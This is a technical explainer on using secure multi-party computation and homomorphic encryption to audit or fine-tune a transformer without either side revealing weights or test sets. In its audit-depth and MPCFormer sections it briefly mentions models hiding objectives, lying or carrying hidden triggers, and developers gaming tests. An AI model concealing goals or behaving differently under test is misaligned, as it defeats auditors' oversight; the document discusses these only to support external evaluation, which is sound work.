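# Secure multi-party computation and homomorphic encryption for auditing and fine-tuning a transformer without seeing its weights

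## Running a secret model on secret test inputs: the setting and the terms

Secure multi-party computation (MPC) is a branch of cryptography in which several parties jointly compute a function of their data while each keeps its own data private. Homomorphic encryption (HE) is a form of encryption that allows additions and multiplications on encrypted numbers, so people can process data they cannot read. Andrew Yao posed the founding problem of MPC in 1982, and Craig Gentry built the first encryption scheme for arbitrary computations in 2009. In the 2020s researchers applied both methods to the transformer, the neural network design behind large language models. Most of them had in mind a customer who wants to send a medical record or a contract to a company's model without showing it to the company. An auditor who wants to test the model without showing the company the test has much the same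 problem, but often needs to see more of the model than a customer does.

In this setting, the developer holds the weights, the billions of numbers that are produced by training and determine how the model behaves. The auditor is an outside party with test inputs, or with data for further training. Such audits already take place, on narrow terms. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only external investigation after autonomous OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed beforehand. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

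### What each side wants to hide

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) lists the secrets on both sides. The developer's most important secret is the weights, since a leading model costs tens of millions of dollars to train and anyone who steals the weights has the model. The developer may also want to hide the architecture (the number, type and size of the layers), the training data and methods, and the details of its safeguards. Activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes on the way to an answer, also need to be hidden to the extent that someone could reconstruct the model from them.

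The auditor's main secret is the test set. Once a developer has seen the questions, the questions may end up in training data, accidentally or deliberately, and later scores would then partly measure memory. Some test sets also contain dangerous material, for instance on cyberattacks. Bucknall and colleagues count the auditor's methods and metrics as secrets too. They draw a comparison with the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software recognised the official test from cues such as the position of the steering wheel and ran the emission controls properly only during the test. An AI developer would not need software to detect a test, because it controls the system and usually knows when a test is under way.

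They put the conflict in set notation. Let $P_D$ be what the developer wants to keep private and $R_A$ what the auditor requires from the developer. Likewise, let $P_A$ be what the auditor wants to keep private and $R_D$ what the developer requires from the auditor. A mutual privacy problem exists when both $P_D \cap R_A$ and $P_A \cap R_D$ are non-empty. An auditor who wants to study activations needs something computed from them, whereas a developer can do without reading the test questions if it has assurance that the auditor stays within agreed bounds. Watching the auditor is the easiest way to get that assurance. If the two sides can fix in advance which function of the model the auditor may compute, the developer has less reason to watch.

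Mutual privacy means protecting both the auditor's inputs and the developer's weights in one computation. Private inference is the broader term for running a model so that the weights, the inputs or both stay hidden from the party that does not own them. Papers often use the two terms interchangeably. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, examined 62 systems and found that 49 protect both inputs and model. Even in those 49, "model privacy" generally covers only the weights, and the architecture, matrix sizes and input length usually remain visible.

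### What a transformer computes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A lookup table called the embedding turns each token into a vector, and a stack of layers with the same structure then transforms the vectors. Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion weights, has 32 such layers.

Each layer begins with attention, which lets every token draw on information from others. Write the token vectors as the rows of a matrix $X$. The layer multiplies $X$ by three weight matrices to get queries $Q = XW^Q$, keys $K = XW^K$ and values $V = XW^V$, and computes

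$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,$$

where $d$ is the length of a key vector. The entries of $QK^{\top}$ score how relevant each token is to each other one. Softmax turns a row of scores into positive numbers that sum to one, by the rule $\text{softmax}(x_i) = e^{x_i}/\sum_j e^{x_j}$, and the layer uses those numbers to take a weighted average of the values. Several of these computations, called heads, run side by side.

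After attention comes a feed-forward step, $W_2\,\phi(W_1x + b_1) + b_2$, where $\phi$ is an activation function, a smooth curve applied to each number separately. Many models use GELU. The Llama family uses a gated version with a similar curve, SiLU: $W_2(\text{SiLU}(W_g x) \odot W_1 x)$, where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Normalization steps keep the numbers in a steady range by dividing them by a measure of their spread, which requires computing an inverse square root.

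After the last layer, a matrix product gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called its logit. The program picks one token, adds it to the input and runs the model again. The simplest rule picks the token with the highest score, but most practical systems draw at random from the most likely candidates (Avitan, Baruch and colleagues, 2025, *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data*). *Towards Efficient Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) divides the process into two stages. The prefill stage handles the whole prompt at once and stores the keys and values. The decoding stage reuses them and adds one token at a time. An answer of 500 tokens takes about 500 passes through the model, and each pass can start only after the previous one finishes.

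Matrix products consist of additions and multiplications, which MPC and HE both support directly. Softmax, activation functions, normalization and the choice of the highest score require exponentials, divisions, roots and comparisons, which the designers of a private system must replace or handle with special sub-protocols. Matrix products take most of the time in ordinary computation, but under cryptography the non-linear functions tend to take most of it. *Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites an MPC baseline in which these functions took more than 85 per cent of the running time.

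### Gradients, fine-tuning and LoRA adapters

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce a loss function $L$, which measures how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones. The gradient lists, for every weight $w$, how much $L$ would change if $w$ changed slightly. A program computes it with a backward pass, which works through the layers in reverse order and uses the activations from the forward pass. Training then moves each weight against its gradient, $w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\partial L/\partial w$, with a small step size $\eta$, and repeats this many times. Fine-tuning continues the process on an already trained model with a smaller, more specific set of examples.

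A LoRA adapter reduces the work of fine-tuning. It leaves a weight matrix $W$ unchanged and trains a low-rank correction, so that the layer uses $W + BA$, where $B$ is tall and thin and $A$ is short and wide. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-8 adapter adjusts 65,536. The backward pass still has to run through the frozen weights, because an adapter in an early layer affects the loss only through the later layers.

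Who owns an adapter depends on the case. *Practical Secure Inference Algorithm for Fine-tuned Large Language Model* (2025) pairs a public base model, which users run themselves, with a secret adapter that stays on the server where it was trained. In an audit, by contrast, the base model is the developer's secret. The adapter is trained using both the auditor's data and the developer's weights, so it may contain information about both. The developer and auditor have to agree beforehand who, if anyone, may hold the adapter.

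### What the privacy promise means

Cryptographers define security by comparing a real protocol with an imaginary process that relies on an incorruptible third party. In the imaginary process, the developer gives this party the weights $w$ and the auditor gives it the inputs $x$. The party computes an agreed function $f(w,x)$, returns the result to the auditor and forgets everything else. A real protocol replaces the third party with messages between the participants. *Security and Composition of Multiparty Cryptographic Protocols* considers the protocol secure if running it is "just as good" as the imaginary process.

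Lindell (2017), in *How To Simulate It*, gives the exact version. A party's view of a protocol consists of its own input, its own random choices and every message it received. The protocol is secure against a curious auditor if there is an efficient algorithm $S$, the simulator, that can fabricate a convincing view from the auditor's input and output alone. In simplified form,

$$S\big(x, f(w,x)\big) \;\stackrel{c}{\equiv}\; \text{view}_{\text{auditor}}(w,x),$$

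where the sign in the middle means that no efficient test can tell the two sides apart. The reasoning is that if anybody could have made up the messages without the weights, the messages cannot have taught the auditor anything about the weights beyond the agreed output. The same condition protects the auditor. If the developer is to receive no output, a simulator must be able to fabricate the developer's view from $w$ alone.

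This guarantee is strong but has two gaps. A secure protocol, like the imaginary third party, returns the agreed output even if that output reveals a good deal about the weights. It also accepts whatever weights the developer supplies. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a developer may have a commercial reason to swap in a different version for a test, and nothing in the definition prevents this.

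The definition also needs an assumption about how the parties behave. A semi-honest party follows the protocol exactly but tries to learn what it can from the messages it sees. A malicious party may deviate in any way it likes. Lindell calls the semi-honest model very weak because a party that merely picks its random numbers in a non-random way may be able to break such a protocol completely. In his view, the model can suffice where the parties essentially trust each other and want to avoid leaving a record of their inputs elsewhere. That fits a hospital and its software supplier better than an auditor and the company under audit. Yet 55 of the 62 systems that Das and colleagues reviewed assume semi-honest parties, and only 4 allow for malicious ones. Covert security is an intermediate model that guarantees a cheating party is caught with some fixed probability, so it might suit a developer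 with a reputation to lose.

Many fast protocols still use a third party, but in a reduced role. This non-colluding helper may act as a dealer, supplying random numbers that speed up multiplication, or it may do a share of the computing. It need not see any secret, but it must not collude with either side. Li and colleagues note that in the common three-party scheme, any two parties who pool their data break the security. A helper who colludes with the developer exposes the test questions, and one who colludes with the auditor exposes the weights, so a developer would have to choose its helper very carefully.

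### Three arrangements, against an ordinary API

The baseline for these methods is the application programming interface (API), through which an auditor sends prompts to the developer's servers and receives answers. An API already hides the model's weights and architecture from the auditor, but the developer sees every question, as Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024) stress in *TRUCE*. They cite a survey in which 42 per cent of the papers reviewed may have leaked test data to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in this way, 4.7 million samples in all. Some developers offer to retain no data, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an outsider could verify this. The makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, kept their fully private questions away from OpenAI's o3 model for this reason and used a "semi-private" set instead.

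Cryptography offers three ways to change this.

**Encrypted inputs.** The auditor encrypts its test inputs and keeps the key. The developer runs the model on them with unencrypted weights and returns an encrypted answer that only the auditor can decrypt. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) built such a system in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*. They state that it does not protect the server's weights, which they treat as public. *Encryption-Friendly LLM Architecture* (2024) applies the same division to fine-tuning. The server trains an encrypted adapter on the client's encrypted data, alongside unencrypted base weights. Here too the base weights stay secret only because they stay on the server, and the paper sets aside the theft of models through their answers. The auditor gets the equivalent of an API whose operator cannot read its questions,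 while the developer's weights are about as safe as before. The developer does lose a little protection in two ways. In Fan and colleagues' system, the client looks up the embeddings before encrypting, so an auditor would need the embedding table, which is part of the weights. A developer who cannot read the questions also can no longer spot an auditor whose questions are designed to extract the model.

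In shared computation, the developer and auditor split both the weights and the inputs into secret shares, which are random-looking pieces that reveal a number only when combined. They then compute on the shares together, possibly with a helper. Some protocols use homomorphic encryption for part of the work. Neither side sees the other's data or the full activations, so the privacy is mutual. The weights' secrecy now depends on the cryptography, because the exchange with the auditor involves shares or encryptions of them. Rajore and colleagues used this method to test Llama2-7B between two machines, one for the model's owner and one for the owner of the test set. Both sides had to know the architecture.

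**Encrypted weights.** The developer encrypts the weights and gives them to the auditor or a third party, who runs the computation. An auditor who holds one fixed set of encrypted weights can be sure that every question went to the same model, which an API does not guarantee. But an auditor who also held the decryption key could decrypt the weights, and a developer who held it could read whatever it was sent to decrypt. *SONNI* (2025) describes a solution using multi-key encryption: each side encrypts under its own key, the product of the two ciphertexts is encrypted under both keys, and decrypting it takes a partial decryption from each side. In *Collaborative Homomorphic Computation on Data Encrypted under Multiple Keys* (2019), several model owners keep encrypted models in a cloud under a joint key, and the decryption is itself an MPC protocol. *Towards Practical Privacy-Preserving Solution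 for Outsourced Neural Network Inference* (2022) gives the key to a protected area of the cloud's processor, so the parties must again trust a chip. None of these schemes by itself stops a malicious auditor from disguising the encrypted weights with a random mask and submitting them for decryption as if they were a result. Because the developer cannot see what it is helping to decrypt, it needs some proof that the ciphertext came from the agreed computation.

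| Arrangement | Who computes | Hidden from the developer | Hidden from the auditor | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API | Developer | Nothing | Weights, architecture | The developer does not keep or use the questions |
| Encrypted inputs | Developer | Inputs, activations, outputs | Weights, except any embedding table the auditor needs | The developer runs the agreed computation |
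| Shared computation | Both, perhaps with a helper | Inputs, activations, outputs | Weights, activations | Any helper stays neutral; in most systems, both sides follow the protocol |
| Encrypted weights | Auditor or a third party | Inputs, and outputs if the decryption is set up for it | Weights, activations | Nobody can decrypt alone, and only agreed results get decrypted |

If an auditor only wants answers to questions that it does not mind showing, an API will do and cryptography adds nothing but cost. Hidden questions are the obvious gain. A less obvious one concerns the inside of the model. Suppose that an auditor has a probe, a small classifier that reads activations and scores them for signs of lying. In its simplest form the probe is a secret vector $p$, the activations are a vector $h$ that the developer guards, and the score is their product $p \cdot h$. Without cryptography, either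 the developer hands over $h$ or the auditor hands over $p$. A private protocol can release the score alone, so that the auditor never reads the activations in full and the developer never learns what the auditor was looking for. (The auditor still has to get the probe from somewhere, and fitting one takes many activations, so that step may have to run under protection as well.)

### How deep an audit goes

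*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts model access into black-box (questions and answers), grey-box (some internals, such as logits or activations) and white-box (full access to activations and gradients). It classes fine-tuning on the auditor's own data as grey-box and access to gradients as white-box, which makes sense as a ranking of what a developer exposes. The order of difficulty is different for cryptography, because fine-tuning requires computing gradients repeatedly. Here it is more useful to sort audits by what has to be computed under cryptographic protection.

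Reading outputs requires forward passes and a choice of token at each step. Measuring activations adds little, since a forward pass already produces them, but computing gradients requires a backward pass. Fine-tuning requires many forward and backward passes, plus hidden storage for the changed weights or the adapter between steps.

Deeper access can reveal things that a model's outputs do not show. According to Charnock and colleagues, fine-tuning helps to bring out harmful behaviour that a model does not normally display, and gives a more reliable upper bound on what it can do. Goyal and colleagues describe an auditing game in which a team with the weights and training data uncovered a model's hidden objective and a team with only an API did not. In their own lie detection experiments, on four language models of 24 to 72 billion parameters, they gave a probe access to the hidden layers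 one at a time, starting from the output end. Only the first layer opened was crucial, and further access did not always help with kinds of lie that the probe had not been trained on. In tests on small classifiers, more data and computing power mattered more than access for estimating unfair treatment of groups. These results are encouraging for private audits, since a protocol that releases one score from one layer may capture much of the benefit for some questions, but they are thin evidence for audits that look for something nobody has yet described.

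### The hardware alternative

An enclave is a hardware-isolated area of a processor that runs code on data hidden from the machine's owner. The chip signs a fingerprint of the program it has loaded (attestation), so the developer and auditor can both check the program before sending it encrypted weights and test inputs. The enclave decrypts them, runs the model at nearly normal speed and releases the agreed result. Rajore and colleagues timed Llama2-7B at 0.0530 seconds per sample on an ordinary Nvidia H100 processor, 0.0535 seconds with the chip's confidential mode switched on, and 12.3 seconds under MPC. An enclave can also hide the architecture. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports a mutually confidential test of a small language model with enclaves, but calls for large efficiency improvements before such methods can serve frontier models. Both parties must also trust the manufacturer,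 its signing keys and the chip's resistance to attacks that read secrets from timing or power use. If they do, they have little reason to accept a running time more than 200 times as long. The case for cryptography is strongest when one party does not trust the chip, for example when the developer and the auditor answer to rival governments and only one of those governments has jurisdiction over the chip maker.

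## Computing a transformer on secret shares

The developer and auditor compute on secret shares of the model layer by layer. Each does what it can on its own shares, and they exchange messages for operations that depend on both parties' shares.

### Sharing, adding and multiplying

Shares are whole numbers in a ring, where arithmetic wraps around at a fixed limit, as hours do on a clock. Most systems use the integers modulo $2^{64}$, but the example below uses 4,096 as the limit to keep the numbers short.

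Weights and activations are fractions, so the parties first convert them to fixed-point numbers by multiplying by a power of two and rounding. With a scale of 16, an auditor's input of 1.5 becomes $x = 24$ and a developer's weight of 2.25 becomes $w = 36$. Negative numbers occupy the upper half of the ring, so −1.5 becomes 4,096 − 24 = 4,072.

To share $x$, the auditor draws a random number, here 3,000, sends it to the developer and keeps 24 − 3,000, which is 1,120 in this ring. To share $w$, the developer draws 700, sends it to the auditor and keeps 3,432. One share alone reveals nothing, because every value from 0 to 4,095 was equally likely.

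The auditor and the developer can add two shared numbers without exchanging messages. The auditor adds its two shares and gets 1,820, and the developer adds its two and gets 2,336. Modulo 4,096, these sum to 60, which represents 3.75.

Multiplication is harder, because $(x_A + x_D)(w_A + w_D)$ contains the terms $x_A w_D$ and $x_D w_A$, whose factors belong to different parties. Donald Beaver published the standard solution in 1991. Someone prepares a Beaver triple in advance, which consists of two random numbers $a$ and $b$ and their product $c = ab$. All three are secret-shared, so neither party knows any of them. The parties use their shares to compute $\varepsilon = x - a$ and $\delta = w - b$, and reveal these differences to each other.

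| | Auditor's share | Developer's share | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 1,120 | 3,000 | 24 |
| $w$ | 700 | 3,432 | 36 |
| $a$ | 2,100 | 2,496 | 500 |
| $b$ | 3,333 | 853 | 90 |
| $c = ab$ | 1,234 | 2,806 | 4,040 |
| $\varepsilon = x - a$ | 3,116 | 504 | 3,620 |
| $\delta = w - b$ | 1,463 | 2,579 | 4,042 |
| $xw$ | 2,294 | 2,666 | 864 |

The auditor sends 3,116 and 1,463, the developer sends 504 and 2,579, and those are all the messages. Both sides now know $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, which reveal nothing about $x$ and $w$ as long as $a$ and $b$ are random and nobody uses them again. The rest follows from

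$$xw = (a+\varepsilon)(b+\delta) = c + \varepsilon b + \delta a + \varepsilon\delta .$$

Each party computes the first three terms with its own shares of $a$, $b$ and $c$, and one of them (here the auditor) adds $\varepsilon\delta$. The two results, 2,294 and 2,666, add up in the ring to 864, which is 24 × 36.

### Truncation

Both inputs were scaled by 16, so their product, 864, is scaled by 256. The parties have to divide it by 16 to restore the original scale, which gives 54, representing 3.375. Without this step, the scale would grow with every multiplication until the numbers overflowed the ring.

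The method that takes the least work is for each party to divide its own share by 16 and drop the remainder. This gives 143 and 166, which add up to 309 instead of the correct 54. The original shares, 2,294 and 2,666, add up to 4,960, which exceeds the ring size of 4,096. Arithmetic in the ring would normally remove the extra 4,096, but the division turns it into an extra 256, which stays in the result. The dropped remainders, 6 and 10, also add up to 16, so the result is missing one unit. Correcting for both errors gives 309 − 256 + 1 = 54.

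Practical versions of local truncation correct for the extra turn by having one party read its share as a negative number. The developer's 2,666 becomes −1,430, which truncates to −89, and 143 − 89 is 54. This works only if the sum of the shares goes around the ring. The shares 500 and 364 also add up to 864, but without going around, and the same rule gives −202, or −12.6 instead of 3.375. The chance of failure is roughly the product divided by the size of the ring, both in their encoded form, or about one in five here. In a 64-bit ring with 16 fractional bits, truncating a product equal to 100 fails about once in 43 million times, and the result is then off by about four billion. Smaller products fail less often, but a 7-billion-parameter Llama model applies its activation function to 45 million freshly truncated numbers in one pass over 128 tokens.

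Local truncation also fails to meet the simulation-based definition of security, as shown in 2023 work cited by *Sigma* (Gupta, Jawalkar and colleagues, 2024). The rounding error depends on the random shares, and each party knows one of them, so the result is no longer a function of the inputs alone. This does not by itself mean that the model can be stolen, but the developer is relying on the security proof. *Sigma* therefore computes both corrections under protection, using secret comparisons to check whether the number wrapped around the ring and whether the remainders added up to a whole unit. If the protocol designer knows that a number stays in a limited range, the first correction takes little work, with an exchange of two bits in one round.

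### Rounds

A round is an exchange of messages that has to finish before the next step can begin. Beaver's method works for matrices as it does for single numbers, so a whole matrix product needs only one round. The parties open $X - A$ and $W - B$ and use a prepared matrix $C = AB$. Passing 128 tokens through a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix takes 2.1 billion multiplications, but each party sends only about 17 million numbers, all in that one round.

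To compare two numbers, the parties find the sign of their difference. The sign is the top bit of the sum of the shares, and it depends on carries from all the lower bits, which neither party can see. *MPCFormer* (Li, Shao et al., 2022) describes how CrypTen, an open-source MPC framework, finds the sign. The parties use an adder circuit to convert the difference into shares of its separate bits, which takes six rounds for 64-bit numbers, and then use a seventh round to convert the sign bit back into additive shares.

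Finding the largest of 128 attention scores takes a knockout tournament with seven levels. Each level needs a comparison and then a multiplication to select the larger score, so the maximum takes about 56 rounds. All the tournaments in a layer can run in parallel, but the layers must run in sequence, so a model with 32 layers needs 1,792 rounds. If a message takes 30 milliseconds to cross the network, the parties wait about 54 seconds for these rounds, not counting the time to compute the exponentials.

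The other non-linear functions have no exact form in additions and multiplications, so protocols approximate them in sequential steps. For the exponential, CrypTen uses $e^x \approx (1 + x/2^t)^{2^t}$, which takes $t$ successive squarings. For a reciprocal $1/x$, protocols commonly use Newton's method, which starts from a guess $y$ and repeats $y \leftarrow 2y - xy^2$. A similar rule, $y \leftarrow y(3 - xy^2)/2$, gives the inverse square root. Each iteration of these two rules needs several multiplications in sequence, each with its own communication round and truncation.

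Li, Shao and colleagues timed BERT-base, a 12-layer language model from 2018, on a 512-token input. It took 59 seconds with CrypTen and less than one second without it.

| Function | Data exchanged | Time communicating | Time computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix products | 3.5 GB | 2.5 s | 5.0 s |
| GELU | 14.8 GB | 9.6 s | 1.4 s |
| Softmax | 50.3 GB | 34.1 s | 5.9 s |
| Everything else | – | 0.3 s | 0.2 s |

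Communication took 79 per cent of that time, and the processors were idle for most of it. The number of arithmetic operations is therefore a poor guide to the running time here, although it predicts the running time of an ordinary model fairly well.

### Where the randomness comes from

The worked example assumed that a Beaver triple was already available. MPC systems differ mainly in who supplies the triple or how they avoid needing one, and this choice also determines whom the developer and auditor have to trust.

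**Two parties alone** can make their own triples with oblivious transfer, a protocol in which a receiver picks one of a sender's two messages without learning the other or revealing which it picked. Suppose one party knows $u$, the other knows $v$, and they want shares of $uv$. For each bit $j$ of $v$, the first party offers a random number $r_j$ and the number $r_j + 2^j u$, and the second party picks according to its bit. The numbers picked add up to $uv + \sum_j r_j$, so if the first party takes $-\sum_j r_j$ as its share, the two hold shares of the product. Every 64-bit cross term takes 64 transfers. Oblivious transfer extension makes this practical by using a few computationally heavy transfers to produce any number of transfers that need little computation. The two parties don't have to trust anyone else, but they must exchange a lot of data. Zeng and colleagues cite a two-party system,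 CrypTFlow2, that exchanged 371 GB and took an hour over a wide-area network to classify images with ResNet-50, a network with far fewer parameters than BERT. Homomorphic encryption can replace much of this traffic, and most recent systems without a third party use it.

**Three parties, of whom no two collude,** can do without triples altogether. In replicated secret sharing, a number is the sum of three random pieces, $x = x_0 + x_1 + x_2$, and party $i$ holds two of them, $x_i$ and $x_{i+1}$ (counting in a circle). The product $xy$ has nine terms, and every one of them involves a pair of pieces that some party already holds. Each party takes three of the terms, which for party $i$ come to

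$$x_i\,(y_i + y_{i+1}) + x_{i+1}\,y_i .$$

Each party adds a random mask to its share of the product, chosen so that the three masks cancel out, and sends the result to one neighbour to restore the overlap between their shares. For a matrix product, each party can add up all its terms first and send one number per entry of the result. To multiply 128 tokens by the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, each party then sends about half a million numbers instead of 17 million. However, the third party has to stay connected throughout.

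**Two parties with a dealer** leave the preparation to a third party, who hands out random numbers in the offline phase and then drops out. CrypTen's dealer supplies Beaver triples. Sigma's dealer supplies function-secret-sharing keys, which handle much more of the computation. Function secret sharing splits a function $g$ into two keys, each of which hides $g$, and whose outputs on any input $y$ add up to $g(y)$. In Sigma, both parties see the masked number $\hat{x} = x + r$, but only the dealer knows the mask $r$. The dealer splits the shifted function $g(\hat{x} - r)$ into two keys, and each party evaluates its own key on $\hat{x}$ without sending anything, which gives them shares of $g(x)$.

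If $g$ tests whether a number is negative, the two parties can make the comparison without exchanging messages, except for one exchange if the next step requires the masked answer. The same comparison took seven rounds in CrypTen. The building block is a distributed point function, which equals one at a single secret position and zero everywhere else. It also lets two parties read an entry from a public table without learning which entry they read, though each has to go through the whole table. Most of the extra computation is calls to AES, a standard cipher that runs well on graphics processors. The dealer has to make new keys for every pass through the model, and must know the model's architecture to do so.

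### Softmax, GELU and layer normalization

*PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023) describes a three-party system that approximates each function closely enough to run an existing model without retraining. To compute softmax on one attention row, the parties find the largest score and subtract it from every score, so that no exponent is positive and no exponential can overflow. They set the exponential to zero wherever the exponent is below −14, because the result would be too small to represent with their 18 fractional bits. For the rest, they approximate $e^x$ by $(1 + x/32)^{32}$, which takes five squarings. At $x = -1$ this gives 0.362, where the true value is 0.368. Each party adds up its shares of the exponentials locally. Together they then compute one reciprocal of the sum and multiply every entry by it, which takes much less work than dividing each entry separately.

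Sigma, by Gupta and colleagues, replaces the squarings with lookup tables. With 12 fractional bits, $e^{-x}$ rounds to zero once $x$ reaches 16, so only 16 bits of $x$ matter. A single table for 16 bits would have 65,536 entries, so Sigma splits $x$ into an upper and a lower byte, with values $u$ and $v$, and uses $e^{-(u+v)} = e^{-u}e^{-v}$. This takes two tables of 256 entries and one multiplication. Sigma also looks up the reciprocal in a table, since the sum of the exponentials always lies between one and the number of scores.

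Both systems still need the tournament to find the maximum. Kei and Chow (2025), in *SHAFT*, removed it by treating softmax as the end point of a gradual process. Let $s(t) = \text{softmax}(t\,x)$. At $t = 0$ every entry is equal, at $t = 1$ the result is the softmax of $x$, and in between each entry changes at the rate

$$\frac{ds_i}{dt} = s_i\Big(x_i - \sum_j x_j s_j\Big).$$

Following this rule in small steps requires only additions and multiplications, with no exponential, reciprocal or maximum. Earlier work used this method for image networks, but a wider spread of scores requires more steps, and a transformer's scores can require 128 or 256. Kei and Chow first clip the scores to a fixed range, so the number of rounds no longer depends on the length of the input.

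GELU is almost zero for large negative inputs and almost equal to $x$ for large positive ones, so only a short interval around zero needs to be approximated. The parties cannot check which case applies and skip the others, because that would reveal something about the activation. PUMA therefore makes three comparisons (with −4, −1.95 and 3), computes two polynomials, of degree three and six, for the middle interval, and multiplies each candidate by a secret bit that is one only for the right case. Its error stays below 0.015. Sigma starts from ReLU, which is $\max(0,x)$ and takes one comparison, and looks up the difference between ReLU and GELU in a table. Because that difference is symmetric and vanishes beyond ±4, 256 entries are enough, and the protocol takes five rounds on a graphics processor. SHAFT fits a Fourier series, a sum of sine waves, which takes a single secure multiplication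 and has a maximum error of 0.0046.

In layer normalization, the parties can compute the mean without communicating because it is a sum. They square the deviations from it in one round, add the squares, compute one inverse square root for the whole vector, and multiply the deviations by it. The size of the sum of squares isn't known in advance, and a table of inverse square roots for every possible value would be enormous. In Sigma, the parties convert the sum into a rough floating-point number, with 6 bits for its order of magnitude and 7 for its leading digits, and use those 13 bits to look up the result in a table of 8,192 entries.

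Shared computation can also hide the embedding table from the auditor, which needs the table if it encrypts its own inputs. In PUMA, the auditor would share only the token's ID, and the developer would not see which token it was. The parties compare the shared ID with every ID in the vocabulary to get a shared vector that has a 1 at the token's position and 0s elsewhere. They then multiply this vector by the shared table.

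### From BERT to 13 billion parameters

MPCFormer replaced GELU with the simpler function $0.125x^2 + 0.25x + 0.5$ and the exponential in softmax with $(x+c)^2$. These are poor approximations, so the team used distillation, retraining the altered model to imitate the original's attention patterns, hidden states and outputs. They ran it on CrypTen between two Amazon cloud machines, each with a V100 GPU, over a 10-gigabit network. On film reviews of 512 tokens, the altered BERT-base took about 11 seconds under MPC, 5.3 times as fast as the original under MPC, and its accuracy was 93.9 per cent, compared with 94.1 for the original. On GLUE, a collection of shorter language tasks, it was 2.2 times as fast, and the average score fell from 82.8 to 80.3.

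This trade-off may suit a customer, but it is bad for an auditor. The retrained model matches the original on the tasks used for distillation, and an audit often looks for behaviour outside those tasks. Retraining might remove a hidden trigger or a rarely used dangerous skill, or it might introduce a new flaw. Dong and colleagues also found that MPCFormer did not implement layer normalization properly, and instead estimated its overhead using a kind of normalization that needs less computation. When they made the same substitution in an ordinary BERT-base, its score on a grammar task fell from 0.616 to −0.020, which is no better than guessing.

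PUMA kept the model as it was. Its scores on BERT and RoBERTa models stayed within 0.011 of the originals, and it ran about 1.4 to 2.4 times as fast as MPCFormer's system with the original functions. It was also the first MPC system to run LLaMA-7B, with seven billion parameters. On three Alibaba cloud servers, each with 128 processor threads and a terabyte of memory, and with a round trip of 0.1 milliseconds between them, Dong and colleagues put in 8 tokens and got one token back after 200 seconds and 1.8 GB of traffic. A second token took a further 164 seconds. (Some later papers list PUMA as a two-party system, but these results need three servers.)

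Sigma brought the time down to seconds by running the computation on graphics processors and having a dealer do the preparation. Gupta and colleagues used two machines, each with one A6000 graphics processor, on a 9.4-gigabit local network. One pass over 128 tokens took 23 seconds and 12 GB of traffic for Llama2-7B, and 38 seconds and 19 GB for Llama2-13B. The larger model predicted the last word of a passage correctly 72.99 per cent of the time, compared with 73.14 per cent without cryptography. Over a 305-megabit link with a 60-millisecond ping, the same pass took more than 8 minutes.

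The 38 seconds cover only the online phase. For the same pass, the dealer needed 41 seconds to generate 419 GB of keys and 357 seconds to send them. A thousand test questions, at one such pass each, would need 419 terabytes of keys. The dealer can send the keys days ahead. Each further token of an answer also needs keys, so an audit that reads long answers needs far more than one that only scores a prompt.

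SHAFT is the strongest of the more recent systems that rely on secret sharing alone, at least for smaller models. Two parties run it, using randomness prepared in advance. The conference paper reported 25 to 41 per cent less communication than Sigma at about the same speed. In December 2025 Kei and Chow corrected these figures to 62 to 70 per cent less communication and 1.8 to 2.4 times Sigma's speed. The correction also reduced SHAFT's lead over BumbleBee, which uses encryption as well as secret sharing, from about five times to between 2.6 and 3.7 times on a local network. Corrections this large are a reason to treat small differences between published systems with caution. In *SoK*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) checked whether earlier results could be reproduced and reran representative systems under standardized conditions.

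The SHAFT experiments used BERT, GPT-2 and an image transformer, all with at most a few hundred million parameters, so they do not show that its lead holds for models of Llama's size. The experiments on Mosformer, a system by Cheng, Xia and colleagues (2025) that also uses function secret sharing, have the same limit. Mosformer protects against parties who break the rules, and its online speed on BERT and GPT-2 is comparable to that of SHAFT and other systems that assume semi-honest parties. If that holds for larger models, a system may not need the semi-honest assumption, which fits an audit badly, to be fast. Even so, the largest of these models is far smaller than a frontier model, and results for the step from 13 billion parameters to 70 billion and more are still projections.

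### The third party in an audit

All the fast systems above depend on a party besides the developer and the auditor. In the worked example, the two sides exchange $\varepsilon = 3{,}620$ openly. A dealer who remembers $a = 500$ and learns $\varepsilon$ can add them modulo 4,096 to get 24, the auditor's input. Adding $\delta = 4{,}042$ and $b = 90$ in the same way gives 36, the developer's weight. A dealer who colludes with either side can do this for every number in the computation. Sigma's masks are vulnerable in the same way. In PUMA, any two of the three parties can combine their shares to recover the secret values.

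Neither side could detect this collusion, because it can take place after the audit. The auditor only has to record the messages and later ask the dealer for its random numbers. A hacker who breaks into both offices could get the same data without anyone's cooperation. A leak also does more harm to the developer, which cannot get its weights back, than to the auditor, which can write new questions at some expense. The developer therefore has more reason to refuse a particular third party, and an auditor should expect it to insist on a say in the choice.

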